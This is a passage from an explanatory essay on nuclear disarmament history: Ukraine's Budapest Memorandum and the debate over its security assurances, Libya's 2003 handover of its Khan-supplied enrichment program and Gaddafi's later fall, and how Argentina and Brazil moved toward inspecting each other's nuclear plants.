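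Most of these are promises to leave Ukraine alone, which the United States and Britain could keep by doing nothing. Only the fourth and sixth call for action, and neither commits anyone to defend Ukraine. The fourth covers only nuclear aggression, so a conventional invasion does not trigger it. It also requires the signatories to take the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The sixth commits the signatories to talk, but sets no deadline and no penalty for refusing.

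### Negotiating one word

The English title refers to security "assurances". American officials chose that word carefully because they used "guarantee" for the kind of commitment they had made to their NATO allies. But Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both.

In January 1994, the three delegations met in Moscow to make sure that the Trilateral Statement meant the same in all three languages. The Americans read out a statement for the official record, saying that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts should be understood in the sense of the English word "assurance". The Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed this. Pifer put it more bluntly to Newsweek: "We wanted nothing to suggest that there would be a military commitment" (Averre, 2026, *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*).

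The Ukrainian negotiators therefore knew what they were being promised. They asked what the United States would do if Russia broke its word. Pifer remembers the answer as "we're not sending the 82nd Airborne", an American parachute division, but "we will do things". He says the two sides never worked out what those things would be because they were dealing with Yeltsin, who despite his flaws accepted Ukraine's right to exist within its borders.

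Ordinary Ukrainians had less reason to know this, because their own text used the word "guarantees" and the explanation of that word was in the diplomatic record. Yeltsin had also told Kravchuk at the signing in Moscow that Russia and the United States would give Ukraine "full guarantees of security". Ukraine's government treated the memorandum as an international treaty and published it in a collection of its treaties, but registered it with the United Nations only after Russia had broken it. The registration date was October 2, 2014, according to the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994).

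The choice of word mattered for what the United States and Britain owed Ukraine, but it hardly changed Russia's obligations, because the UN Charter already barred Russia from attacking its neighbors. Russia also signed a friendship treaty with Ukraine in 1997, and it went on to violate the Charter, the treaty and the memorandum. A more binding text in 1994 might have brought Ukraine more help, but there is little reason to think the text alone would have restrained Russia.

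### Crimea and the full invasion

Russian troops seized Crimea in February and March 2014, after mass protests had driven Ukraine's pro-Russian president from office. Ukraine asked for consultations under the sixth paragraph. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, declined to attend. Russia annexed Crimea on March 18, and its forces then stirred up a war in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. Days before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene the signatories.

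Russian officials have given several arguments that Russia did not break the memorandum. Vladimir Putin suggested in March 2014 that a revolution had created a new state in Ukraine, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. Russia nevertheless kept demanding that the new government pay the old one's gas debts. The Russian foreign ministry argued that Russia had never promised to force any part of Ukraine's population to stay in the country. But Russia had promised to refrain from using force, and its soldiers took over Crimea before the referendum there. In 2016 Lavrov said that Russia's only obligation under the memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. That obligation is in the fifth paragraph, but the first three paragraphs contain others.

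The United States and Britain condemned the seizure of Crimea and imposed sanctions. They trained Ukrainian soldiers, but the United States held back lethal weapons until the first Trump administration approved anti-tank missiles. After the 2022 invasion, both countries sent far more weapons. President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops from the start, largely because of the danger of nuclear war with Russia.

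Ukrainians often describe this as a betrayal by the West as well as by Russia. Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* refers to the moment when Ukraine's "guarantors failed to act". That charge is wrong under the memorandum's wording, because the two Western powers respected Ukraine's borders and came to consult. It is fairer as a complaint about what Ukraine had reason to expect. The Americans had said they would "do things", but what they did in 2014 was not enough to make Russia return Crimea or to deter a larger invasion.

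Möser, the historian of South Africa's disarmament, calls the memorandum "a profoundly useless document" in the 2025 exchange on Budjeryn's book. Clinton told an Irish broadcaster in 2023 that he regretted helping persuade Ukraine to give up the weapons. On December 5, 2026, the memorandum's 32nd anniversary, he wrote that "Ukrainians kept their word" and could expect the other signatories to keep theirs, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

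### The case for keeping the bomb

The best-known argument against the trade appeared before Ukraine made it. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces, and that no state, including the United States, would give it a meaningful security guarantee. He concluded that nuclear weapons were "the only reliable deterrent to Russian aggression". He also thought a large Ukrainian army would make war more likely than a nuclear force would. As Russia was taking Crimea, Marginal Revolution's *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993* (2014) reprinted his warning that great powers sharing a long, unprotected border often become rivals out of fear.

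Mearsheimer was right about the guarantee and that relations with Russia might turn bad. But *The case for a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent* wrongly forecast in its abstract that Ukraine would keep its weapons "come what may", and the last of them left three years later.

His argument has gained support in Ukraine since 2014, and more since 2022. In October 2024 Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership of NATO, though he added that it was choosing NATO. Russia's arsenal has also kept American troops out of Ukraine, which shows how much protection nuclear weapons can give. Sinovets, a Ukrainian scholar of nuclear policy, concludes that the case "does not bode well" for those who want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

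People who now cite Mearsheimer tend to leave out that he was advising Washington, and that he wanted it to quietly encourage Ukraine to build a deterrent from the day it became independent. Instead, the United States and Russia both opposed this. Calling the trade a mistake in hindsight therefore requires assuming either that American policy would have been the opposite, or that a poor new country could have built a nuclear force against the wishes of both powers.

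Calling the trade a mistake also means assuming that a Ukrainian nuclear force would have deterred what Russia did. It might well have prevented the march on Kyiv in 2022. Whether it would have prevented the seizure of Crimea in 2014 is less clear. Russia used soldiers without insignia and took the peninsula with few shots fired, so a Ukrainian threat to respond with a nuclear strike would have been hard to believe. Other attacks have been made on states with nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

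### The case for the trade

Steven Miller, a Harvard security scholar, answered Mearsheimer in the same issue of Foreign Affairs. *The case against a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent* opens by granting that the arguments for a Ukrainian bomb "are not trivial". Miller's side of the debate emphasizes the danger of turning inherited warheads into a working deterrent. Russia would have had a strong reason to act before Ukraine gained launch control, while Ukraine still had no usable deterrent to stop it.

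Pifer puts more weight on what Ukraine would have lost. Trying to keep the weapons would have blocked its partnership with the United States, its special relationship with NATO, large aid programs and cheap international loans. By the second half of the 1990s Ukraine was among the top recipients of American aid. Pifer helped make the deal, so he has a stake in defending it, but given the state of Ukraine's economy his broad argument is hard to dispute.

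Replying in the same exchange, Budjeryn accepts one correction that seems to help the other side. She had written that Moscow kept control of the three central warhead stores in Ukraine, but a Ukrainian missile general's memoir supports Pifer's recollection that Ukrainian forces took charge of them in 1992. Ukraine therefore had custody of more of the arsenal than her book said. She argues that the basic choice was the same, because Ukraine still could not have replaced the warheads as they aged. Budjeryn had already called the popular story of regret a "facile narrative" in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (2016).

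This side, too, makes assumptions. One is that the isolation would have lasted. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions on them within about three years. Ukraine was more fragile than India and depended more on outsiders, so the comparison is not close, but it shows that Western governments sometimes get used to a new nuclear state. This side also assumes that good relations with the West were worth more than a deterrent would have been. Those relations did not prevent the 2022 invasion, though they probably made it easier for Ukraine to get the weapons that have kept it in the war.

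Defenders of the trade also say that nobody could have foreseen the invasion. Pifer writes that American and Ukrainian officials failed to foresee what Russia would do, and that Ukraine might have decided differently if it had seriously expected an invasion. Kuchma told Averre that he "could not have foreseen" how Russia would change under Putin. Yet Kravchuk had told Clinton in January 1994 that Yeltsin would not rule forever and that Ukraine worried about Russian expansion. Kravchuk saw the risk, but it seemed remote, and Ukraine had bills due immediately.

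Ukraine had a third option, which was to rely on conventional defense. Barry Posen, an American military analyst, drew up a plan for this in 1994, which the MIT Security Studies Program has republished in *Barry Posen's 1994 defense concept for Ukraine*. He proposed a fighting retreat through the eastern half of the country and a firm defense west of the Dnipro River. He thought this could inflict heavy losses on an invader but would eventually fail unless other countries sent fuel, ammunition and replacement weapons. Ukraine let its army decay instead, and in 2014 it had few units ready to fight. In 2022, with a much better army and extensive foreign help, it held far more ground than Posen had expected.

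On the evidence, giving up the warheads was a reasonable decision. They were losing value over time, and Ukraine exchanged them for things it badly needed. However, the deal offered weak protection. Ukraine had asked for a binding guarantee, but the United States had refused, and holding out longer would have risked the rest of the deal with no sign that the answer would change. The more avoidable mistake was relying on the assurances for twenty years without building an army that could provide some of the same protection.

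### A new guarantee

Ukraine is again asking for protection, this time in return for ending a war. In December 2025 Andrii Sybiha, the foreign minister, called the Budapest Memorandum a byword for "a failed security arrangement", according to RBC-Ukraine's *'Ukraine no longer trusts empty promises'* (2025). The lawyer Mykhailo Soldatenko, in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (2025), argues that any ceasefire deal should include the guarantee that Ukraine did not get in 1994.

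American envoys have been negotiating with both sides during 2026. One of them, Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, has said a deal could include "Article 5-style security guarantees". Article 5 of NATO's treaty obliges every member to help one that comes under attack. But as Averre points out, each ally decides what help to give, so a promise that merely resembles Article 5 could mean very little. Kuchma doubts that anyone can be certain Article 5 would work even inside NATO. He wants the new agreement to spell out "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances", details the negotiators of 1994 never discussed.

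Russia's terms leave little room for that. Russia demands that Ukraine give up four eastern regions, stay out of NATO and accept no foreign troops, and it wants NATO to pull its forces in Eastern Europe back to where they were in 1997. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who used to work on treaties, told Newsweek that Russia was concerned with its own security and did not want NATO to encircle it.

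Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that a binding commitment to Ukraine is not in the US interest. It proposes "armed neutrality", in which Ukraine would have no outside guarantee but would get help, mostly from Europe, to build forces strong enough to deter Russia. This is close to what Posen suggested in 1994.

Pifer thinks some Russian ideas are workable, including limits on intermediate-range missiles, and that small agreements like these could build some trust. But he says that if Ukraine accepts Russia's limits on foreign forces and alliances, "the guarantees will be meaningless".

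## Why did Libya hand over its program, and did that cost Gaddafi his rule?

Muammar Gaddafi began trying to get nuclear weapons in 1970, the year after he seized power in Libya, and gave up in December 2003. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air strikes. The program could do very little in 2003, which weakens the common view that he would have survived if he had kept it.

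Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished bomb. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the American and British effort to coerce Libya, reports that his representatives asked China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and that all three refused. He admitted in 2004 that in the early days nobody had thought about where or against whom Libya might use the weapon. He began to talk about using it to deter the United States after April 1986, when American aircraft bombed Libya in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin nightclub and hit one of his homes.

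### What Libya had bought

Libya's main supplier was A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work and then sold the technology abroad through a network of middlemen. Khan made his first offer in January 1984, but a Libyan official judged the work beyond the country's abilities. Libya bought some drawings and parts from him in 1991, and the Libyans thought they had overpaid. They went back to Khan in 1995. In late 2001 or early 2002 they paid him between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant, with installation and training.

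In a series of reports to its board, the IAEA worked out what Libya's program had produced. The figures below come from three of them: *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004), the August 2004 report of the same name, and the closing report of September 2008. The IAEA called Libya's versions of two Pakistani centrifuges "L-1" and "L-2"; the L-2 is the more advanced. Uranium hexafluoride (UF6) is the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas.

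| | What Libya had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate ("yellowcake") | 2,263 tonnes in 6,367 drums | A way to turn it into UF6 |
| UF6 | About 2 tonnes | Most of the 20 tonnes first discussed |
| Conversion plant | A modular plant from Japan, partly assembled | The UF6 unit, and instructions |
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 complete, and parts for 200 more | Rotors and magnets for the 200 |
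| L-2 centrifuges | 2 test machines, and many parts from an order for 10,000 | All the rotating parts |
| Weapon design | Drawings and manufacturing instructions | The ability to make the components |

*They Will Laugh at Us* notes that Libya declared only about 1,000 tons of its yellowcake. According to the IAEA, Libya had no duty to report the rest because it had arrived before the country's safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980. The yellowcake was also of little use to Libya, because centrifuges can't enrich it until it has been converted, and Libya had no working conversion plant.

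Libya therefore depended on Khan for UF6, and he had not sent enough for a bomb. UF6 is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so 2 tonnes made from natural uranium contain a little under 10 kg of U-235. That is well short of a significant quantity, even if an enrichment plant could recover all of it.

By April 2002 Libya had begun to assemble three cascades (linked chains of centrifuges) of 9, 19 and 64 L-1 machines. *They Will Laugh at Us* describes the smallest as operational, but the IAEA found that none of them was complete. Technicians had spun L-1 machines at high speed, though by Libya's account never with uranium inside. Inspectors did find traces of highly enriched uranium on some of the equipment, but after comparing them with samples from Pakistan, they concluded that the traces had come with the parts, at least one of which had been in use abroad until 1987.

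Khan's network was supposed to finish the L-2 plant by June 2003, but large shipments began only in December 2002. When inspectors arrived in January 2004, they found the parts still in their boxes. None of the boxes held rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that separate the uranium and are among the hardest parts to make.

Libya had received the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002. It said it had not checked whether they were any good. The IAEA called this "surprising" given how much effort was going into enrichment. By 2008 the agency had found no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not design or make the components.

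### From Lockerbie to the first secret talks

Libya had tried to trade the program away long before the Iraq war. Libyan officials told Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, in interviews in 2005 and 2006 that they had tried to offer it to the United States before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992. The Americans were not interested. In December 1988 Libyan agents had blown up an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people, and the victims' families had become a powerful lobby. The US government wanted Gaddafi gone, so he had nothing to gain by disarming.

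In August 1998 the United States and Britain separated the Lockerbie dispute from the dispute over Libya's weapons. The UN would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, but American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, the UN suspended its sanctions, and secret talks with American and British officials began in May.

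The Americans suspended the talks during the 2000 election campaign because they feared leaks, then resumed them in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks. William Burns, the lead American negotiator, told the Libyans that his government had no interest in overthrowing Gaddafi. At almost the same time, Gaddafi's officials were paying Khan for the enrichment plant.

### The approach to Britain and the *BBC China*

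In early 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the British intelligence service MI6 that Libya wanted to resolve concerns about its weapons. Talks began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 negotiated with Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief. Libya settled the Lockerbie case that August.

Very few people knew about the talks. President George W. Bush assigned them to the CIA, and his officials kept them secret from John Bolton, the State Department's hard-line head of arms control, and from Israel, which might have bombed the Libyan sites. Israel nearly found out at the first meeting, in Geneva, when former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the hotel breakfast room where Kappes and Allen were waiting for the Libyans. Allen ran to intercept the Libyans and took them to another floor.

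The talks made no progress for months. In September, Gaddafi met Kappes and Allen in the office that American bombers had targeted in 1986 and angrily denied having any banned weapons.

In early October, acting on information from the CIA's sources inside the Khan network, American and British agents had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, stopped at Taranto, Italy. They removed five containers of centrifuge parts, listed on the cargo list as used machine parts. Bolton, who did not know about the talks, wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference. The White House stopped him, and on October 7 Kappes and Allen told Kusa privately about the parts.

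Saif al-Islam later said that keeping the seizure quiet had reassured his father, because a government looking for an excuse to attack would have made it public. Libya let in a team of American and British experts within two weeks, but its officials still claimed that they wanted only nuclear power. On November 20, in a hotel in the English countryside, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's nuclear program. When the experts returned in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over the weapon drawings, which Western intelligence had not known about.

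The deal almost collapsed after television stations showed American soldiers with the captured Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, on December 14, and Gaddafi asked to postpone the announcement. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, promised him in a half-hour phone call that Britain and the United States would respond positively if he was clear about what he had and agreed to give it up. Libya's foreign minister made the announcement on December 19.

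### Emptying the warehouses

Libya had asked for a guarantee of its security but handed over the equipment without one. The conversion plant, the sensitive UF6 and the weapon documents went to the United States in January 2004, and the last of the centrifuge equipment had gone by early March. Russia took back the unused HEU fuel for Libya's research reactor. The people who seized the cargo of the *BBC China* had missed one container, which arrived in Libya that March. Libya reported it and sent it on.

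The IAEA had learned about the program only on December 20, 2003, and now had to find out whether Libya had hidden anything. Kelley was one of the two weapons specialists it sent. They had one day with the drawings before the Americans and British took them away. They used these to list the machines and explosives Libya would need, then visited about 20 sites to look for them. Libya let them in almost everywhere but refused to show them government orders and financial papers. Kelley believes it refused mainly because these documents would have exposed corruption.

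Libya's first history of the program was four pages long and left out its dealings with Khan before 1995. The IAEA learned of those dealings in 2007 from members of Khan's network. By 2008 the agency had still not confirmed where Libya's UF6 came from, though Kelley states that North Korea produced it from Pakistani uranium.

Because of these gaps, the agency in its final wording mostly called Libya's account "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it said it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it. Kelley remembers cooperation ending quickly once the sanctions were lifted, but the IAEA reported that Libya had continued to give inspectors more access than its agreements required. Kerr notes that the agency later drew its broader conclusion for Libya, as it had for South Africa.

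### Was it Iraq?

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, told voters in 2004 that the Iraq war had frightened Gaddafi into disarming. Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement five days after American troops caught Saddam Hussein. But Libya had already shown the visiting experts the most secret parts of its program by December 12, before the capture, and the capture made Gaddafi hesitate.

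The effect of the invasion of Iraq is harder to dismiss. Kelley writes that Libya gave up its program "upon witnessing" the invasion. The usual objection is that Saif al-Islam approached MI6 before it began, but American troops had been gathering around Iraq for months by then, so Gaddafi could already have feared an invasion. In March 2003 he told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that nobody could be sure of not being a target.

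Fear pushed Gaddafi toward a deal, but *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that it also made him cling to the program, because he thought a confession would give the United States its case for war. He placed his largest order with Khan after September 11, when American threats had become more believable. The *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya half a year after the invasion of Iraq.

Isolation had been hurting Libya since long before the Iraq war. By 2003 the country was pumping about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, unemployment stood at 25%, and only the United States could lift the sanctions that mattered most. This pressure explains why Libya was already offering a deal in 1992, eleven years before the war. It explains less well why the deal came in 2003, except that Libya had by then resolved the Lockerbie dispute, which had been an obstacle to a deal.

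Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005/06), compared three periods of American pressure on Gaddafi to find out why only the last one worked. From 1981 to 1988 the United States used sanctions and air strikes, and failed. From 1989 to 1998 it relied more on sanctions imposed together with other countries, with mixed results. It succeeded between 1999 and 2003, when it combined pressure with direct talks. They concluded that a strategy of this kind has to meet three conditions:

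1. The demand must be in proportion to the means. A state may change a policy under limited pressure, but its ruler will not agree to his own removal.
2. Each side must understand what it will get for what it gives.
3. The target must believe that refusing will have consequences.

They add that much depends on politics inside the target country, where the elite can either block outside pressure or pass it on to the ruler. This fits Libya well. Braut-Hegghammer, writing in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, describes a contest between officials who wanted to end the country's isolation and a faction of radicals, soldiers and people allegedly profiting from the black-market deals. Anderson Peck, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics*, writes that the regime had studied the costs and benefits of nuclear weapons since the late 1980s, and that officials had come to see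 them as a passive deterrent with no positive use.

### Did the Libyans know that the program was failing?

The program Gaddafi traded to the Americans may have been worthless. Some of the officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed told her that there had not been much of a program and that Libya had done well out of the deal.

Saif al-Islam and Matuq Matuq, who ran the program, told her that Libya had been about five years from being able to build a weapon. She calls this "clearly unrealistic" but thinks that senior officials may have believed it. Both men had a reason to exaggerate, since a more advanced program would make giving it up look like a bigger sacrifice. But the government probably wouldn't have paid Khan at least $100 million for a new plant if it had known the program was hopeless. The program's failures probably made it easier for the reformers to argue for a deal but didn't convince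 Gaddafi that he was giving up nothing.

The seizure of the *BBC China* in October 2003 deserves more weight than it usually gets. Until then, Gaddafi could negotiate about better relations while denying everything and continuing to buy. After it, he knew the Americans could see his purchases, and the recording later showed him that they could also listen to his officials. At each stage Libya admitted roughly what the other side had already shown it knew. For ten years he had wanted sanctions lifted, and he could no longer achieve that while secretly keeping the program.

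### What the Americans and British promised

Gaddafi got less than an explicit promise not to overthrow him, although some accounts say he disarmed in return for one. Burns said in 2001 that the United States was not seeking regime change, Bush sent a message in November 2003 expressing a personal wish for friendship, and Blair gave his assurance by phone. When the Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact, they were told they had to disarm before anyone would guarantee anything. Braut-Hegghammer confirms that they never got a security guarantee.

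In June 2006 Britain signed a joint letter with Libya in which each country promised not to use force against the other's territory or political independence. The United States signed nothing similar.

The other rewards came more slowly than Libya had hoped. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within a year and a half, restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006, and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism that June. In 2007 Libya won a seat on the UN Security Council. But the officials Braut-Hegghammer met in 2005 and 2006 already felt cheated. The economic revival had not come, and they resented speculation that Gaddafi had acted because he feared sharing Saddam's fate. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, adds that Libya was still waiting for the weapons it had expected to buy and for help with civilian nuclear power.

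In November 2009 Gaddafi tried to use the last of his highly enriched uranium as leverage. Libya refused to let a Russian aircraft collect used research reactor fuel containing about 5 kg of it. According to American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published the following year, Saif al-Islam complained to the US ambassador that Libya had not received what it was owed. The fuel sat under light guard for about a month before Libya released it.

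### The 2011 war

The uprising began in February 2011. *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016) estimates that at least 1,000 people had died before any foreign government intervened. On March 17, with Gaddafi's forces advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American, British and French forces began bombing two days later, and NATO soon took over the campaign. On October 20 rebels caught Gaddafi near his home town of Sirte and killed him.

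*They Will Laugh at Us* says this broke a promise by both governments and clearly breached the letter Britain had signed. Britain could reply that the Security Council had authorized force, which is a fair defense of the strikes that stopped the advance on Benghazi but a weaker one of the months of bombing that followed. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Gaddafi rather than to protect civilians. It also claims that he did not target civilians, which is hard to reconcile with the Security Council's finding in February 2011 that his forces were attacking them systematically.

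Burns acknowledged in his memoirs that Gaddafi had kept his side of the bargain on weapons and terrorism. Years before the uprising, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's hardest considerations in 2003 was that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to back a popular revolt.

### Could Libya have had a bomb by 2011?

Saif al-Islam and Matuq estimated that Libya could have built a weapon by the end of 2008, more than two years before the 2011 uprising. Libya would have needed rotors for thousands of centrifuges and the skill to keep the machines running together, but its engineers had not completed a cascade of nine. It would also have needed far more UF6. Even the 20 tonnes it had discussed with the network held enough recoverable U-235 for only about two bombs. Finally, it would have had to turn a set of drawings into a working device, and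 it had none of the manufacturing capability to do so.

Money could have solved some of these problems. Libya had bought a precision workshop to support the centrifuge program. Its engineers had also gone to another African country to study a complete set of supporting equipment that was waiting to be shipped for the 10,000 L-2 machines. If everything had arrived and worked, the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs a year.

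But Iran, which had many more scientists, began buying centrifuge technology from the same network in 1987 and did not enrich uranium in a full-size cascade until 2006. It had no bomb in 2011 either. Libya had already been trying to build or buy centrifuges for about twenty years.

Libya would also have had to do all this while the CIA watched. By the autumn of 2003 the Americans had informants in Khan's network, a recording of its negotiations with Libya and a shipload of its parts. If Gaddafi had refused a deal, they would hardly have let the remaining shipments through. Libya was therefore very unlikely to have a weapon by 2011. More likely, it would still have been under sanctions with a half-built plant, and there is a good chance that someone would have bombed the plant by then.

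If Gaddafi had somehow got a nuclear weapon, it might well have saved him. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) thinks that other states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. Nuclear weapons would have been useless against the rebels, but his army was winning until the air strikes began, so he may have needed only to keep NATO out.

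People who say Gaddafi should have kept the program are right that giving it up weakened his bargaining power. Even a weak program gave him leverage, because Western governments wanted it gone and couldn't be certain how weak it was. But he could trade it away only once, and he handed over nearly everything of value within three months. Ukraine, by contrast, had exchanged its warheads for nuclear fuel in stages and could stop sending them if the fuel did not come. When Libya's rewards came late, it had little left to withhold except yellowcake and a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel.

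Libya's highly enriched uranium was also gone by 2011. An unfinished program would not have deterred NATO, but Western governments would still have wanted something from Gaddafi, and they would have had a reason to think about what would happen to the material if his state collapsed. Published accounts of the White House debate over intervention suggest that none of President Barack Obama's senior advisers brought up the 2003 deal. Nuclear weapons came up only when Obama asked junior staff for their opinions, and a few worried that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed a bomb.

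## How did Argentina and Brazil come to inspect each other?

Argentina and Brazil handed over no equipment and kept their enrichment plants, so they did not lose bargaining power as Libya did when American planes took its equipment away. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear material, an arrangement no other two countries have.

Much of the evidence about how Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other comes from retired officials. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript of a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro at which historians questioned former diplomats and nuclear officials about newly declassified documents. The editors warn that these witnesses tended to describe a smoother process than the documents show. Both foreign ministries have long presented the process as a triumph, partly to fend off demands for stricter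 international inspections.

### Secret plants under two military governments

In 1980 generals ruled both countries, and each army had plans for a war with the other. The two governments had also spent more than a decade quarreling over Itaipu, a huge dam that Brazil was building with Paraguay on the Paraná River, a few miles upstream from Argentina.

Argentina and Brazil did agree that the NPT protected the existing nuclear powers and their industries at everyone else's expense, and neither would join. They also kept the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement banning nuclear weapons in Latin America, from taking effect on their territory.

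American policy hardened these views. A 1978 law stopped US nuclear exports to countries that would not open all their plants to inspection. The Carter administration held back fuel for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru, and it persuaded West Germany to deny Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology. Both countries responded by developing the technology themselves, partly in secret.

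Argentina built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. It used gaseous diffusion, an old method in which compressors force uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. In 1979 Brazil started what Brazilians later called the "parallel program". The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories and budgets. The core funding came from a deal to trade uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil. Brazil bought small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China and acquired centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe.

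The navy came to dominate the Brazilian effort. It developed centrifuges at Aramar, its research center at Iperó in São Paulo state, because it wanted fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine. None of this broke the NPT because Brazil, like South Africa when it built its bombs, had not joined the treaty.

### Did either country want a bomb?

There is little evidence that Argentina wanted a nuclear weapon. Julio Carasales, an Argentine diplomat who wrote several histories of the subject, called his country "the so-called proliferator that wasn't". After Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands in June 1982, some Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help secure the islands, but the military was already losing power. The elected president who followed, Raúl Alfonsín, appointed a committee to review the nuclear agency's activities, and it concluded that the agency's work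 under the generals had been exclusively peaceful. That finding is somewhat credible because Alfonsín's government put the junta's leaders on trial and had little reason to protect their reputation.

In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed that Brazil's air force had drilled deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, a military area in the Amazon, and reported that they were for nuclear tests. The government told Argentina they were for storing nuclear waste. A year earlier the army minister, General Leônidas Gonçalves, had publicly supported building nuclear weapons. In 1990 the science minister, José Goldemberg, disclosed that the armed forces had given the new president, Fernando Collor, a secret 50-page document with plans for a weapons program.

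In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) found that some Brazilian officers favored developing nuclear weapons one day but never got much political support. The navy, which won the struggle for money and authority, argued against weapons. In October 1983, the CIA reported that it had no evidence of a Brazilian nuclear weapons program.

The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), a summary by the project behind the Rio meeting, describes a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. That is probably right about the two governments' fears of each other, but it does not settle what Brazil's air force wanted the shafts for. They could have been meant for nuclear tests even though Brazil could not yet make the material for a bomb. South Africa had prepared its shafts in the Kalahari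 two years before it had enough uranium for a device. Most likely, no Brazilian government decided to build a bomb, but part of the military prepared in case one did.

### The generals start talking

The idea of mutual inspections outside the NPT came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, who suggested it on visits to both capitals in August 1977. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed it at once. The Argentines liked it and raised it with Brazil repeatedly in the following years.

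Argentina and Brazil could make little progress on nuclear cooperation until they settled their quarrel over the Itaipu dam. They tried to draft a nuclear agreement four times between 1967 and 1979 and failed each time. In October 1979 they and Paraguay signed an agreement on the dam. Seven months later Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, visited Argentina, where he had lived as a child while his family was in exile. It was the first visit there by a Brazilian head of state since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla signed a nuclear cooperation accord.

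The accord provided for scientific exchanges and technical cooperation but gave neither side a right to inspect anything. Both countries were secretly working on enrichment at the time. But the heads of the two nuclear agencies already knew and liked each other from IAEA meetings, and their staffs now had official reasons to visit each other.

Brazil found out about Pilcaniyeu in November 1983, when Argentina's outgoing military government wrote to Figueiredo that it had learned to enrich uranium and was about to announce it. The letter leaked to *Folha*, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a bomb. Figueiredo sent the Argentine government his congratulations.

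The news of enrichment at Pilcaniyeu surprised Brazil, according to Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who then worked for its National Security Council. But a diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires looked into the area's electricity supply and found too little power to run the compressors for enrichment on any significant scale. Brazil's nuclear establishment still sped up its work. Mallea and colleagues ask how Brazil would have reacted to an industrial-scale plant, but say they cannot tell.

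### Presidents in each other's plants

| Date | Step | Argentina's government | Brazil's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1980 | Nuclear cooperation accord | Military | Military |
| November 1983 | Argentina tells Brazil about Pilcaniyeu before announcing it | Military | Military |
| November 1985 | Joint declaration at Foz do Iguaçu | Elected | Civilian, chosen indirectly |
| July 1987 | President Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu | Elected | Civilian, chosen indirectly |
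| September 1987 | Brazil tells Argentina about its own enrichment before announcing it | Elected | Civilian, chosen indirectly |
| April 1988 | President Alfonsín visits Aramar | Elected | Civilian, chosen indirectly |
| November 1988 | Sarney visits Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza | Elected | Civilian, chosen indirectly |
| November 1990 | Both renounce nuclear explosions and adopt a common accounting system | Elected | Elected |
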